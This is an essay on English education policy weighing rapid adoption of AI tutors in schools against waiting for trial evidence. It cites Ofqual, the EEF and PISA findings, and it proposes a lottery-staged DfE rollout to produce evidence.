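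Two-lane assessment follows from Seldon's view that exams have become an end in themselves. He told Essential Surrey that technology could give pupils feedback while they learn, with less stress than high-stakes tests. Ofqual is more worried about cheating. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reported that plans for written coursework in reformed qualifications will face "far more scrutiny". The assessment company No More Marking goes further in *How should England's curriculum & assessment review respond to AI?*, arguing for keeping exams and reducing or removing written coursework, because a pupil who hands in AI-generated work has skipped the exercise the work was meant to provide.

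These positions conflict only if the continuous evaluation counts towards grades and pupils do the work unsupervised. If it takes place in class and only helps teachers decide what to teach next, cheating matters much less. Trials raise a separate problem, because researchers need a test that is the same in every school and independent of the product. If an AI tutor both taught and assessed pupils, the evidence of whether it worked would come from the product itself, and with fewer national exams, researchers would have fewer results to check it against.

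### The case for waiting

AI can make pupils look more successful while they learn less, as happened with an ordinary chatbot in the Turkish experiment. Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told a conference of school trusts in October that "outsourcing" pupils' thinking to AI is an "assault" on human potential. In the speech, reported in Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026), he warned against indiscriminate use but did not call for a ban.

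Schools also have a stronger duty to be careful than a teenager choosing an app, because attendance is compulsory and pupils cannot easily refuse software that a teacher has set for homework. If the software is bad, it may affect a whole year group, and those pupils cannot get the lost time back. On this view, the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to introduce a product to show that it helps, not on others to show that it does harm.

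The EEF has described an "urgent evidence gap" on how AI affects learning (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *A learning curve* (2025) found gaps in both the oversight and the evaluation of AI in edtech, and described the field as often opaque. Some educators also object to the way technology reaches schools. The Foundation for Education Development's *Equipping Education for the Age of AI* (2025) argues that education does not need "another wave of technology imposed from outside". The foundation does want AI that supports teachers and inclusion, but with schools' needs put first.

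New international results appear to strengthen the case. Project CAISE's newsletter, *CAISE Notes* (2026), summarises findings from PISA, the OECD's study of 15-year-olds, which covered more than 760,000 students in 91 countries. After adjustment for social background, students who never used AI for schoolwork did better in science than those who used it. The gap was much smaller for students who used AI for early research or to help them learn than for those who had it summarise texts or draft assignments.

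However, students who used AI only once or twice a year were among the lowest scorers, along with daily users. Using AI that rarely can hardly have lowered anyone's science score, so at least part of the gap must come from other differences between the students. Such differences may also explain why weekly users who had learned to critically assess AI output scored higher than non-users. They may have gone to better schools.

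Waiting for trials would not satisfy every critic. Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, argues that England has become good at testing whether interventions work but may be asking the wrong questions about AI, and that better evidence does not by itself overcome disadvantage. For example, a trial might show that an AI tutor raises maths scores, but it would not settle whether poorer pupils should have AI tutors while richer pupils have human ones.

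### The government's position

The government is building AI tools and testing them at the same time. It has promised AI tutors to schools by the end of 2027, while the Testbed Programme runs until 2030. A spokesperson responded to Seldon and Bunting by pointing to Lucy Powell's reforms and to a new curriculum that will teach digital skills and how to spot disinformation, but neither accepted nor rejected their plan.

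Ministers have since sounded more cautious. In November, Paul Waugh said AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a scheme that pays companies to develop AI tutors, unless Waugh meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The government should explain the difference, because a headteacher could reasonably conclude that one part of the DfE is promoting what another opposes.

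Building and testing the tutors at the same time makes sense, because researchers need a working tutor to test. But the schedule allows wide use before there are long-term results. If the tutors reach schools nationally in 2027 and a full trial takes two or three years, many schools will have decided whether to use them before most of the evidence is available.

### Whether delay or a bad product costs more

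Seldon and advocates of caution disagree about how much evidence a school needs before adopting AI, but most of those advocates are not asking for the "perfect certainty" he rejects. The amount of evidence a school needs depends on what it stands to gain or lose.

Suppose a trial of an AI tutor will report in two years, and the tutor will either raise pupils' learning by 0.1 standard deviations a year or, by displacing better teaching, lower it by 0.05. Leaving aside the price, a school that adopts the tutor now could gain 0.2 standard deviations over the two years or lose 0.1, so it should go ahead if it thinks the tutor has a better than one in three chance of working. If the school would have to keep a bad tutor for another three years, the possible loss rises to 0.25, and the chance would have to be better than 56%.

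Nobody knows how likely AI tutors are to work, and the odds will differ between products. Lesson-planning tools are a better choice than tutors, because two randomised trials found that they save teachers time, and a teacher can correct a bad lesson plan before pupils see it. The downside of waiting is also clearer for planning tools. In written evidence to MPs, the Cassandra Foundation said that teachers are already experimenting with general AI tools and that the relief is not reaching those who need it most. Schools have good reason to let teachers use planning tools now, with sensible rules on personal data.

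Supporters of faster adoption also worry about inequality. Private schools are almost three times as likely as state schools to teach pupils what AI is, and 2.5 times as likely to teach them how to use it, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Generation Ready*. The institute also warns that England could fall behind countries such as Estonia, Singapore and South Korea. The gap between private and state schools is a strong reason to teach all pupils about AI but a weak reason to buy AI tutors, since a teacher needs only one computer and a projector to explain how chatbots make mistakes. The Estonian contribution to the institute's work is fairly cautious. It emphasises cognitive offloading (relying on AI to do one's thinking), teacher training and scientific advice before implementation.

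### Whether schools could go back

A one-year subscription used by only one department is easy to cancel, but cancelling is much harder once a trust has signed a long contract, moved its pupils' records into the product and planned lessons around it. Schools can reduce the risk of being locked in by buying one year at a time and insisting on getting their data back in a usable form.

Governments can also reverse a decision to adopt AI, but at a cost. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in some subjects in March 2025, and its parliament removed their status as official textbooks five months later. By then schools had trained teachers and publishers had spent heavily on developing the books.

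Rapid adoption would also remove the comparison group of schools not using the technology, which would be almost impossible to restore. If every school in England started using the same AI tutor in September 2027 and GCSE results rose the next summer, researchers could not tell whether the tutor was responsible, and schools would keep paying for it every year without knowing whether to stop.

### Whether use at home makes caution pointless

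Schools cannot prevent pupils from using AI at home, and about half of teenagers have used it for schoolwork. But regular use is less common than Seldon and Bunting's 87% suggests. Forrest reports that 23% of teenagers who currently use generative AI use it daily or almost daily, or about one in seven of all teenagers. A school's decisions still determine what happens in lessons, how it spends its budget and which tools pupils think their teachers approve of.

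Pupils' use of AI at home does give schools a reason to act. Eton College's *Future Proofed or Left Behind* (2026) describes research with more than 1,000 students in London and Bradford, many of whom worried about relying on AI too much and tried to limit their use. Many also said their school's guidance was unclear or contradictory. Helen Hayes, who chairs the Commons Education Committee, told Tes that schools "urgently need" an AI framework (*Helen Hayes*, 2026). Schools can set clear rules, teach pupils to check answers and move important assessments into the classroom without buying any AI product.

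The argument that schools should buy AI because pupils already use it also assumes that pupils would use what the school buys. In a two-year study that Project CAISE summarised, low-performing students at 18 Tennessee middle schools had access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the Khan Academy learning platform. They opened it on only about a third of the days they used the platform, and many sent off-topic messages or tried to get the answer. The students made faster progress in maths than a comparison group, but the researchers did not attribute this to the AI. Teenagers may like ChatGPT because it will do their homework, which a good tutor would not do.

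A better version of the argument is that pupils will use some form of AI anyway, so schools should offer one that makes them think. Another study in the same district gives this some support. A chatbot appeared automatically, and students had to answer correctly before moving on. They worked more slowly but more accurately, and scored slightly better without AI a week later. This suggests that a school tool can help if it is built into the work, but it doesn't suggest that pupils will choose it over a free chatbot at home.

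The claim about legitimacy needs different evidence. Few young people think schools are preparing them "very well" for AI, but the rest may still consider school worthwhile. Researchers could test the claim by asking pupils over time how much they value school, tracking their attendance, and checking whether either falls faster in schools that restrict AI. Schools could also lose pupils' respect by adopting products that waste pupils' time.

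### Staged adoption

Schools do not all have to start at once, and the DfE could use the rollout of its AI tutors to produce the missing evidence.

Seldon and Bunting's 100 champion schools would be a good place to begin. Suppose 300 schools apply and the DfE, instead of picking the keenest, draws lots to decide when each one starts:

| School year | Schools using the tutor | Schools still waiting | What researchers can compare |
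|---|---|---|---|
| 2027-28 | 100 | 200 | One year of use with none |
| 2028-29 | 200 | 100 | One or two years of use with none |
| 2029-30 | 300 | 0 | Longer use with shorter use |

Under the assumptions that gave a smallest detectable effect of 0.23 standard deviations for a 100-school trial, the first year could detect an effect of about 0.14, or about 0.10 with a baseline that explains half the variation. Splitting the 300 schools evenly would be only slightly more sensitive, so the DfE would lose little by starting with a smaller group. Schools should be easier to recruit because they would all get the tutor eventually unless the results were bad.

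The stages must be far enough apart for early results to affect later stages. GCSE results for the first year would arrive in August 2028, days before the second group was due to start. The DfE could let that group go ahead but announce in advance what result would stop the third, because without such a rule, staging would only slow down a national launch.

Companies and trainers could not reach every school in the same month, so even without a lottery some disadvantaged pupils would have to wait for an AI tutor that may help them. A lottery is a fair way to decide which pupils wait. Those pupils would carry on using free chatbots, so the results would show whether the tutor helps more than what pupils already use, which a school needs to know when deciding whether to buy one.

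The DfE can stagger the rollout only of products it supplies or pays for. A school on the waiting list might buy a rival AI tutor, which would make the government's tutor look less effective. The DfE could ask schools not to buy one for a year or two, but Ofsted would then have to promise not to penalise them for waiting.
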